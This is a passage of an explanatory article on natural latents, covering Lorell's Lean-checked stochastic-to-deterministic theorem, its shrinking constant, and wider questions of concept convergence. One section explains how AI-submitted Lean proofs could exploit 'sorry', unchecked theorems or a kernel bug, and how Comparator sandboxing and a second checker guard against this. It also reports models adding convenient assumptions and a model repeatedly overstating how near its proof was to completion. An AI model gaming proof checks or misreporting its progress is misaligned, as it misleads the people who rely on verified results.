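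If each error of V is at most ε, the theorem limits each error of Γ to 3Cε. Lorell's first value for C was 1,771, which gives a bound of 5,313ε, far above the 2025 bounty's target of 2ε or 3ε.

Even with a constant that large, the theorem rules out an unbounded factor between the best stochastic and deterministic errors, like the log2(1/ε) in the erased-string example. If the best stochastic error goes to zero over a sequence of tables, the best deterministic error goes to zero at least as fast, up to a constant factor.

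### How Lorell found the proof

Instead of repairing the old proof, Lorell spent about a month testing ways to use language models to find proofs and write them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. The announcement contained no prose proof. Lorell joked that the argument was "not suitable for even impolite human company" and admitted that its internals had not been gone over carefully, calling this both a drawback and a selling point of working in Lean.

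Another researcher had tried the same thing with Anthropic's Claude Fable and failed. After about two weeks of prompting, the model produced a similar result with a large constant. The researcher didn't trust it and asked for a Lean version, but gave up after a week in which the model repeatedly estimated that it needed only a couple more sessions. By then it had found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times, and it was unclear how much of the argument was valid. Readers would have had the same doubt about a prose proof from Lorell's models.

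### What a Lean check guarantees

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from Lean's rules. Readers can then know that the conclusion holds without following the argument, but a successful check depends on a few things outside the proof.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and it puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious category. The simplest check is to compile the file. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof, however, and this check can miss a "sorry" in a lemma elsewhere that the theorem depends on. Another command lists every axiom the theorem relies on, including any "sorry". For an ordinary proof, the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool, lean4checker,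 then runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that added a theorem without checking it.

The strictest test uses Lean's *Comparator*, a program built for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. A trusted person writes the statement in one file, and whoever submits the proof supplies a second file containing the statement and its proof. Comparator builds the second file in a sandbox so it can't tamper with the first. It then checks that the two statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

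The kernel itself could also have a bug. Two weeks before Lorell's announcement, a new release of Lean fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that comparator didn't protect against it. Comparator can also run nanoda, an independently written checker that didn't have the same bug, alongside the kernel. A false proof would then have to pass two checkers with different weaknesses, which is possible if someone designs it to, but wouldn't happen through an ordinary mistake in a proof about entropy.

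### Proving the right statement

A more common danger is a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and setting a, b and c to 0 gives a counterexample. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it would compile.

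The statement can also be true but too weak. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, by Xena's count, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, note that theorem-proving benchmarks usually supply the formal statement, so they don't test whether a model can write one that matches the original.

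Lorell's theorem is easier to inspect than most because it needs only finite probability tables, entropy and conditional mutual information. By comparison, the recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. But even a short statement can contain a mistake. If the quantifiers were in the wrong order, so that C could depend on the table, the theorem would follow from Csirmaz's earlier result and would be of little use. It would also be weaker if it assumed that every probability is positive, as the failed proof did. One reader had seen models add such assumptions to make a proof easier.

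That reader had written a formal version of the conjecture without AI before Lorell's announcement. A short piece of code now derives that version from Lorell's theorem, and the result passes comparator. The derivation would have failed if Lorell's statement had been weaker. Readers can therefore learn what the proof establishes from the human-written statement, without reading anything the models wrote.

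Other readers had models check the proof. One had two different models look for exploits and compare the code with the intended theorem, and they found no problem. Another pointed out that reading AI-written text might put a model in a similar state to the model that wrote it, so its approval would be weaker evidence than it seems. The handwritten statement avoids this worry.

### From 1,771 to below 7

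Contributors soon began lowering the constant. One used Claude Fable to get it down to 698, and further Lean proofs brought it to 517 and then 96.

The 698 version of the proof shows why it is worth checking exactly which statement a proof supports. A language model rebuilt it from a clean copy, ran all 8,734 build jobs, and confirmed that it had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms. The model also found that the new constant, 698, was in an intermediate result. The general theorem that other people would import was also correct, but it still had 1,771.

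Another contributor checked the proof with constant 96 on their own machine and expected to lower the constant to about 8.6, but got it below 7. The new version is a single proof, rewritten from beginning to end, that combines ideas from Lorell and two other contributors. It comes with a blueprint, which sets out the proof for human readers alongside its Lean code. Explicit examples show that C is greater than 2, so its true value lies between 2 and 7.

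The same contributor also proved, both in prose and in Lean, that a factor of two is enough in the binary case. The worst example that Harwood and Gillen found for two bits had a ratio of 1.818, so the remaining gap is small.

Lorell wants a constant between about 2 and 5 and a simpler proof, ideally one that constructs Γ. One reader thought we would also learn more from a nearly tight bound. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably uses steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true.

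### What is known about the argument

Lorell could not explain why the problem was so hard and hoped that a simpler proof would provide an explanation. The model that checked the 698 version listed the proof's main tools, which include maximal correlation and Hölder's inequality. The maximal correlation of X1 and X2 is the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. It is 1 − 2q for the noisy copy of a fair bit.

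A short calculation makes it clear why these tools are relevant. Expanding the three stochastic errors of a latent V and collecting terms gives

total error of V = I(X1;X2) + 3 I(V;X1,X2) − 2 I(V;X1) − 2 I(V;X2)

The first term is the constant latent's error. V therefore has a smaller error than the constant latent only if the information it gives about X1 plus the information it gives about X2 is more than 1.5 times the information it gives about the pair.

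When V carries very little information, I(V;X1) + I(V;X2) is, to a good approximation, at most 1 + ρ times I(V;X1,X2), where ρ is the maximal correlation. So V can improve on the constant latent only if 2(1 + ρ) > 3, which means ρ > 1/2. This explains two thresholds from earlier sections. For the noisy copy, small changes to the constant latent stop helping at q = 1/4, where 1 − 2q = 1/2. For two normally distributed readings, the constant latent is best until their correlation reaches 1/2.

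Hölder's inequality is the tool for latents that carry more information. It limits the average of a product f(X1)g(X2) in terms of the sizes of f and g. When the observables depend on each other only weakly, a stronger version holds:

E[f(X1)g(X2)] ≤ E[|f(X1)|^(3/2)]^(2/3) × E[|g(X2)|^(3/2)]^(2/3)

A known duality between such inequalities and entropy implies that the inequality holds for all f and g exactly when no latent is better than the constant one. For the noisy copy, it holds exactly when q is at least 1/4. So for every q in that range, the constant latent is the best stochastic latent, as Harwood and Gillen's searches had indicated, and D/S is 1.

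The difficult tables are those with stronger dependence, where a general proof needs a Γ that records enough of what the observables share without recording much of what they don't. The calculation above doesn't help choose such a Γ.

### More than two observables

According to the model's review, the 698 proof's tools were specific to two variables and might not extend easily to more. A contributor working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has since produced a Lean proof for any number of observables. Like the 698 proof, it compares sums of errors, but its constant depends on the number of observables.

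The first version of the proof covered only weak redundancy, in which the latent must be recoverable after any one observable is removed. The contributor had meant to cover strong redundancy, in which the latent must be recoverable from any single observable, and noticed the difference only after announcing the result. The code now includes bounds for both conditions and for every condition in between, such as a latent that must be recoverable after any three observables are removed.

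A coin-flip example suggests why the constant has to depend on the number of observables, at least for weak redundancy. For n separate flips of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the bias mediates exactly, and its weak redundancy errors total about 0.72 bits however large n is.

A deterministic latent could sort the number of heads into k ranges. Leaving out one flip makes the range uncertain only if the count is right at a boundary, and each boundary adds at most 1 bit to the summed redundancy errors. But the flips within a range remain dependent, because the range leaves some uncertainty about the bias, and this dependence is roughly proportional to n/k². The best k and the total error therefore both grow like the cube root of n. The stochastic error stays at 0.72 bits, so for latents of this kind no single constant works for every n.

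### Why the theorem adds up the errors

One contributor wanted to control the errors separately instead of through their sum. In this version of the theorem, Γ's mediation error would be no larger than V's, and its redundancy errors would be at most a constant multiple of V's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample in the noisy copy of a fair bit.

Let V equal X1 with probability λ and be blank otherwise. Its mediation error is (1 − λ)I(X1;X2), because a blank V removes none of the dependence between X1 and X2. Its redundancy errors are 0 given X1 and λh(q) given X2.

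The constant latent has a mediation error of I(X1;X2), which is slightly more than allowed, so Γ can't be constant. By the earlier argument about cutting a ring of four outcomes, every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors that total at least h(q). The ratio of this total to V's redundancy error is therefore at least 1/λ, which we can make as large as we like by choosing a small enough λ.

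With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, for example, V has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. The constant latent exceeds the mediation limit by only 0.005 bits, but the next best option has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, a hundred times V's. V's total error is 0.530 bits, almost the same as the constant latent's 0.531 bits.

The counterexample works because a stochastic latent can be a random mixture of two other latents. If it also records which one was chosen, each of its errors is a weighted average of theirs. V mixes the constant latent and the copy of X1 in this way, so varying the mixing probability gives every point on the line segment between their errors. A deterministic latent can't be randomized, so it can't reach the points in between.

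Slightly loosening the limit on Γ's mediation error rules out this counterexample. If Γ may have η bits more mediation error than V, the constant latent qualifies when λ is at most η/I(X1;X2), so the ratio can't exceed I(X1;X2)/η. Allowing Γ some multiple of V's mediation error, such as twice as much, also rules it out. Neither change is known to give a true theorem in general, and the contributor who proposed the stricter version is now working on a weaker one.

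Claude Opus 5 suggested another way to strengthen the result, which is to multiply the mediation errors on both sides by a weight w and prove the bound with a single constant for all w. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. It also implies a bound for any other weight, but C grows by a factor of w or 1/w, whichever is larger.

### When the bound is informative

Lorell's theorem turns one kind of natural latent into the other, but it doesn't show that either kind exists with a small error. For the noisy copy with q = 0.1, the best latents of both kinds have large errors, so the theorem holds but doesn't provide a usable concept.

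The theorem can also be true but uninformative, because it guarantees something better than the constant latent only if C times V's stochastic error is below the mutual information. With C = 1,771, that error had to be less than 0.06% of the mutual information. With C = 96 the limit was about 1%, and with C = 7 it is about 14%.

The table applies this test to examples from earlier sections, with errors in bits.

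| Observables | Latent V | Stochastic error of V | Mutual information | C must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy, q = 0.1 | Best known | 0.269 | 0.531 | 1.97 |
| Two batches of 1,000 flips | Bias | 0.997 | 3.88 | 3.9 |
| Noisy copy, q = 0.01 | Best known | 0.067 | 0.919 | 14 |
| Two chunks of gas | Temperature | 1.0 | 22.8 | 23 |
| 200-bit string, erased with probability 0.001 | Copy of X2 | 0.0114 | 199.8 | 17,500 |

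With a constant of 1,771 or 96, only the erased string passed the test. With a constant below 7, the less noisy bit and the gas pass too. The state of a gas is continuous, so strictly the theorem applies to a version rounded to a fine grid, but C doesn't depend on how fine the grid is. Unless someone finds a better stochastic latent, no improvement to the general theorem will make the first row pass, because C is greater than 2.

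In the coin example, applying the theorem to the bias with C = 7 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 6.98 bits, which is worse than the constant latent's 3.88. A good deterministic latent does exist, since sorting the head counts into 16 ranges gives an error of 1.32 bits, but the theorem's bound is too loose to show this. Longer batches share more information, which raises the constant latent's error, while the error of the bias stays near 1 bit. The guarantee therefore becomes useful at about 76,000 flips per batch, compared with about 3 × 10^58 for C = 96.

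The bias with some noise added is a better starting point than the bias itself. Two long batches behave much like two precise instruments, for which the best stochastic latent has a total error of about 0.62 bits. For the coin, the corresponding latent is the bias with about as much noise added as there is in an estimate from one batch. With this latent, C would have to be below about 6.2 for 1,000 flips, and a C of 7 would be low enough for roughly 2,000.

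The constant also affects how closely two agents' latents must agree. Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness theorem limits the difference between two deterministic natural latents to the sum of their total errors. If the best stochastic error is S, and Alice and Bob each use a deterministic latent that meets the guarantee with C = 7, their uncertainty about each other's latents can total up to 14S bits. For the gas, this limit is 14 bits, compared with the roughly 23 bits that the two chunks share.

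In all five examples, people could find a deterministic latent by hand. The theorem would be more useful when only a stochastic latent is known, as in the proposal to search datasets for three variables that each mediate between the other two. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the next step after finding such a triple is to compute the deterministic constraint between the variables. If the triple's errors are small enough, the theorem guarantees that a good deterministic latent exists, but finding it by trying every grouping is practical only for very small tables.

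## Other steps between existence and shared concepts

A good natural latent can exist for some part of the world without two minds sharing a concept of it. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem requires three more assumptions, and the convergence claim requires a further step that no theorem covers.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A natural latent exists for some pair of observables | Proofs and calculations for particular distributions, but no measurements on real data |
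| Both agents make the same predictions about the pair | Assumption of the theorem |
| Both agents divide the world into the same pair | Assumption of the theorem, with an informal argument from physics |
| Each agent's own latents mediate between the pair | Assumption of the theorem, with a bound on the cost if it is slightly false |
| Each agent represents the natural latent as a concept it can use | Outside the theorem, with mixed evidence from observation |

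### Agents who almost agree

Two people never learn from exactly the same data, and neither do a person and an AI system. Agents with nearly the same predictions don't always have nearly the same natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (John Wentworth, 2024) gives an example, with closeness of predictions measured by KL divergence.

X1 is a random million-bit message that enters a communication channel, and X2 is the million bits that come out. If the channel works, X2 equals X1, and the message is an exact natural latent. If the channel is broken, X1 and X2 are independent random strings, and a constant is an exact natural latent. Alice assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working.

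Alice's latent is the message, X1, which mediates exactly. Its only error is the uncertainty about X1 given X2. There is a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the output reveals nothing about the million-bit message, so this error is about a billionth of a bit. Bob's latent is the constant, and its only error is the mutual information between X1 and X2 under his beliefs, which is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are nearly perfect, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

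Their predictions differ by much less. Alice expects the output to match the input, and Bob gives each matching pair about 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability that she does, so the KL divergence of her predictions from his is about 50 bits. The divergence in the other direction is also about 50 bits, because she gives the pairs he expects 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability that he does.

For an N-bit message and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the KL divergence is about M bits and each latent's error is about N/2ᴹ. If N = 2^(M/2), the errors shrink as M grows, but the difference between the latents grows exponentially, so no bound proportional to the KL divergence can hold.

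Fifty bits is a big disagreement, even though it is small next to a million, because the total variation distance between Alice's and Bob's predictions is almost 1, the maximum. In this family of examples, Bob's error is below 1 bit only if he gives a working channel a probability of less than about 1/N, which makes the divergence at least log2 N, or about 20 bits for a million-bit message. So the example doesn't raise a problem for agents whose predictions differ by a fraction of a bit.

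A little shared evidence can also remove the disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob see the first 100 bits of the input and the output, which match. Bob's odds that the channel works rise from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁵⁰, so he and Alice make nearly the same predictions about the other 999,900 bits.

Some readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that the failure was a problem. One pointed out that a short paper about a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists think about the whole brain, so a small update should sometimes change which concepts a person uses. Another doubted that the training data of two language models, or of a model and a human, would differ in the way Alice and Bob do.

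### Latents that survive the disagreement

One of the three repairs Wentworth considered is to replace the KL divergence with a measure under which Alice and Bob are far apart. For total variation distance, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's bound already covers nearby tables, though it weakens as the observables take more values. Wentworth was reluctant to give up the KL divergence because he hopes to connect the theory to thermodynamics.

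Another fix is to define natural latents in terms of the environment's true distribution instead of each agent's beliefs. Both agents would then be looking for the same latents, but neither can observe that distribution directly.

The remaining repair is to require latents that are robust to updates. The resampled latent X′, which replaces each observable with a fresh draw given the others, is a candidate. Let P and Q be the two agents' distributions over n observables. The chain rule splits D(P‖Q) into a divergence for all the observables except Xi and an expected divergence for Xi given the rest. Neither part can be negative, so the second is at most D(P‖Q). Adding up the second parts for all n observables gives

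expected divergence between the agents' rules for drawing X′ ≤ n × D(P‖Q)

For the channel, this limit is 100 bits. Wentworth called the bound mediocre because of the factor of n, but it is far smaller than a difference of a million bits.

A simpler latent Λ for this example is the message if the output matches the input, and "blank" otherwise. Under either agent's beliefs, its total deterministic error is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, roughly ten thousand times smaller than the errors of the original latents. Alice expects a message and Bob expects a blank, but both can use the same concept, a message that got through. One reader similarly suggested that a realistic agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep separate latents for each and assign probabilities to the hypotheses.

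However, the uniqueness theorem gives Bob no reason to prefer this latent to the constant. Under his beliefs, its entropy is only about a billionth of a bit, so the two are practically the same. A robustness requirement would distinguish them, because whatever probability an agent gives to a working channel, the total error of the message-or-blank latent is at most about 2 bits, while the constant's error can reach a million bits. Wentworth and Lorell have also proved that if a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of distributions, and remains so when the weights change, it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. They haven't shown that such a latent exists whenever an ordinary natural latent does.

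### The Solomonoff version

Wentworth's other answer to the problem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The observables are particular strings, x1 to xn, instead of random variables. For example, each string might completely describe one of n drinks that a customer and a bartender both want to sort into types.

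In this version, a fixed machine produces each string xi from a shared program Λ and a separate remainder φi. The conditions become:

- **Mediation:** Λ and all the remainders together are approximately the shortest description of the whole collection.
- **Redundancy:** for each string by itself, Λ and that string's remainder are approximately its shortest description.

A latent Λ that contains all the data satisfies mediation, and an empty one satisfies redundancy. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. The program's length is at most on the order of the two errors plus the logarithm of the length of the data's shortest description. If the customer and the bartender each find a latent that satisfies both conditions, short programs can translate either latent into the other.

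This helps with the channel because there is now a definite pair of strings. If the strings match, their shortest description contains the message once, and the message is a natural latent for both agents. If they don't match, the natural latent is empty for both. When priors differ by a factor of 2⁵⁰, description lengths differ by about 50 bits, which one can add to the errors. Alice's and Bob's latents should then differ by on the order of 50 bits plus a logarithmic term, rather than by a million bits.

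A reader asked how this avoids the problem, since both agents have to observe the same strings. It requires the agents to agree on data instead of predictions. That requirement is reasonable for two customers looking at one bar, but less reasonable for a human and an AI system with different sensors. Shortest descriptions are also uncomputable, so real minds could only approximate these latents.

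The Solomonoff version still assumes that a natural latent exists. Two strings that start with the same random bits and continue with different ones have a natural latent, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that most sets of strings don't.

### Dividing the world into observables

A change of coordinates can create or destroy a natural latent. *Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023), a detailed critique of Wentworth's earlier work, gives the example of two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Suppose both are near +10 or both near −10, with independent normal errors of equal variance. Each position reveals the side, which is an excellent one-bit natural latent.

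Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles. These are independent here, so the constant latent is exact. The side can still be determined from the centre of mass, but not from the distance vector. Alice could use the first description and Bob this one, and they would find different natural latents in the same system.

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions, because interactions are local and an agent's sensors don't usually mix distant patches of space. How an agent describes the contents of each patch doesn't matter, because relabelling the values of one observable leaves every error unchanged. One of the critics still objected that a centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it mixes information from many particles, and that many overlapping local changes of coordinates can add up to one that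 isn't local.

The agents' divisions don't have to be identical. If Bob's latent mediates between two regions, it also mediates between any part of one and any part of the other. Alice's guarantee therefore still holds if her first observable lies inside Bob's first region and her second lies inside his second.

The right division into parts is not obvious even for everyday concepts. A single atom reveals almost nothing about whether it belongs to a dog, so "dog" fails strong redundancy over atoms. Wentworth thinks weak redundancy is too weak a condition, since one can remove far more than a single atom and still recognise the dog. He would like a condition based on whether most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the dog. The obvious version fails because information can be encoded so that any 2% of the parts reveal it but any smaller sample reveals nothing. He suspects that a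 limit on how much information each part can hold would exclude such cases.

In his slides on the convergence claim, Wentworth writes that people can in practice choose chunks of the world with low-dimensional summaries, and that science depends on this being true fairly often. This is a reason to expect useful divisions to exist, but it is weaker evidence that different minds will choose the same ones.

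### What Bob has to know

The theorem also assumes that Bob's latents account for all the dependence between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell regard this as a normal aim for anyone building a model, but an agent with limited memory or narrow interests may ignore some of that dependence.

In the example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, suppose Alice sorts the first head count into 16 ranges, while Bob records only which side of the median it falls on. Bob's latent leaves 2.94 bits of dependence unexplained, and Alice's has a redundancy error of 0.72 bits. The theorem therefore allows up to 3.66 bits of uncertainty about her latent given his, and the actual uncertainty is about 3 of her 4 bits. If Bob only bets on whether heads or tails will come up more often, he has little reason to learn those 3 bits.

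Bob's latent can also meet the theorem's condition by containing far too much information. It might be all of X1, since X1 always mediates. For two chunks of gas, this would be a list of the positions and velocities of all 10^18 atoms in the first chunk. The list determines the temperature, but only because temperature is a function of X1, which Alice could have worked out without knowing anything about Bob. A hard drive that stores X1 would also meet the condition. The theorem therefore guarantees that the information is somewhere in Bob's latent, but not that he has ever thought of temperature.

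Even if Bob's latent is natural too, which rules out this extra detail, one agent may be unable to compute the other's latent in practice. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles values in a way that is easy to apply but infeasible to reverse. If Alice's latent is a million-bit message and Bob's is the scrambled message, the two latents have the same errors, because entropy doesn't depend on how values are labelled, but Alice can't feasibly unscramble Bob's message. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to deal with how minds encode information, and said this was the main thing he was working on.

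A natural latent may also bundle several concepts, which agents may split differently. Any small patch of a rotating gear reveals both the gear's speed and its temperature. Alice might use these two quantities as her concepts, while Bob uses their sum and difference in some units. Each pair determines the other, so the agents have equivalent natural latents, but neither of Alice's concepts matches either of Bob's. Chan and colleagues point out that the mathematics defines only the whole bundle, not how to split it.

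### Too many natural latents

A collection of 100 dogs has about 10^30 subsets. One reader worried that each subset could have its own natural latent, consisting of what all dogs have in common plus whatever else the subset's members share, such as grey fur and three legs. No agent could learn them all. The uniqueness theorem applies once two agents have chosen the same observables, so it doesn't determine which subsets they should choose.

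Under one possible rule, included in the Solomonoff version, the customer and the bartender try to sort the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and different groups are independent. In the exact case, at most one such sorting exists, because any two dependent drinks must be in the same group. The rule would exclude arbitrary subsets of dogs.

But the rule can fail when categories are nested. Suppose every tree's description contains the same 10 random bits. Fir descriptions also share another 5 bits, acacia descriptions share a different 5, and each tree's description has 3 bits of its own. All the trees are dependent, so they belong in one group, but that group has no exact natural latent. The 10 common bits don't explain the additional 5 that firs share, and those 5 can't be determined from an acacia's description.

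Wentworth and Lorell answer this by conditioning on background knowledge. Firs and acacias are independent given the 10 bits common to all trees, so the sorting works if both agents already know those bits. This assumes that the agents share that knowledge. Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents also organise most of it, which would raise the same question about existence one level higher.

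### Condensation

Condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, deals with this kind of layered structure directly. Abram Demski's introduction, *Condensation* (2025), describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to those of natural latents. According to the blog post *Elementary Condensation*, the theory's main claim is roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on it.

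A condensation can have a latent for every set of observables, although most of these latents are usually empty. The latents for all the sets that include a given observable must together determine that observable. *Condensation and Relevance* compares this to a library catalogue that lists which books to fetch for a particular situation.

The score of a set of observables is the total number of bits in the latents relevant to it, counting only what each latent adds to those attached to larger sets. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the observables in the set. In a perfect condensation, the score equals the entropy for every set. The table compares, in bits, two ways of describing two firs and two acacias.

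| Trees to describe | Entropy | Score with separate tree, fir and acacia latents | Score with one latent for everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fir | 18 | 18 | 23 |
| Two firs | 21 | 21 | 26 |
| One fir and one acacia | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| All four | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The separate latents form a perfect condensation. The single latent does worse for firs because it includes 5 irrelevant bits about acacias.

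Eisenstat proves that if two agents both have perfect condensations, their concepts correspond. For each set of observables, one agent's latents for that set and all larger sets determine the other agent's latents for the same sets. The agents would therefore agree on the tree bits, and on the tree bits and fir bits together. A weaker theorem covers imperfect condensations and allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring latents.

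Condensation needs an existence assumption too. A perfect condensation requires that any single observable determine every latent attached to a set containing it, and that the latents explain all the dependence. For two observables, this is the same as requiring an exact deterministic natural latent. If the shared latent Λ is a function of the observables, and each observable's own latent is just a copy of it, the scores exceed the entropies by

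- H(Λ|X1) for X1 alone
- H(Λ|X2) for X2 alone
- I(X1;X2|Λ) for the pair

These are the three errors of a deterministic natural latent, so their smallest possible total for the noisy copy of a fair bit with q = 0.1 is again 0.469 bits. The noisy copy therefore has no good condensation at this value of q.

With more observables, condensation is more general than natural latents. For example, the four trees have a perfect condensation but no exact natural latent by the strong standard. In March 2026, participants in a research residency worked out how the two theories are related. A natural latent with strong redundancy and error ε gives a condensation with error at most 2ε. Conversely, if a condensation is good, then for any group of observables, the latents that contribute to more than one observable in the group together form approximately a natural latent by the weak standard.

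The main example has 36 points in a plane, in four clusters that form two larger groups. The natural way to describe the points uses latents for the groups, the clusters and the clusters' common shape. This description scores well but not perfectly, because one point gives only a rough idea of where the centre of its cluster is. The bias of a coin has the same problem, because one flip gives only a rough idea of the bias.

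The theory also assumes that agents already agree on some observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. And because it combines latents attached to the same set of observables, it doesn't separate the gear's speed from its temperature.

### Three views of the convergence claim

Besides language learning and merged networks, Wentworth and Lorell cite work by Huh and colleagues (2024) as evidence for convergence. It suggests that modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell's view doesn't require every pair of observables to have a natural latent, because a mind can look for the parts of the world that have one. Two minds that benefit from compact and reliable summaries would then have some reason to pay attention to the same parts.

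Chan and colleagues point out that no theorem shows that training or evolution produces minds that do this. They recommend against treating the existing theorems as significant evidence for most of the claims about convergence, and think the evidence from neural networks is mixed. Image networks often develop similar circuits, but Li and colleagues (2014) found features that appeared in one network and not in others. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that networks learned different representations of the same mathematical task, even with the same architecture and order of training data.

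Wentworth mostly agreed that several key claims lacked theoretical support, and admitted that he had been overexcited when he described one of them as basically proven. Theorems with explicit errors for finite systems have since answered the critique's objections about infinite limits and informal proofs. The objections about encoding, the choice of variables and the lack of a theorem about selection still apply. In a later review, one of the critics wrote, "I still stand by our critiques", and added that Wentworth's writing had been far more optimistic than the critic's own view.

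Ruthenis's proposed restriction to sparse, hierarchical systems concerned largest redunds, but a similar restriction could support the convergence claim by making the existence of natural latents follow from the structure of the world. Sparseness alone is not enough, because a fair bit and its noisy copy have no good natural latent when q = 0.1, even though they form about the sparsest system possible, with two variables and one connection. The restriction would also have to limit the noise in each connection or require many parts of the system to carry the same information.
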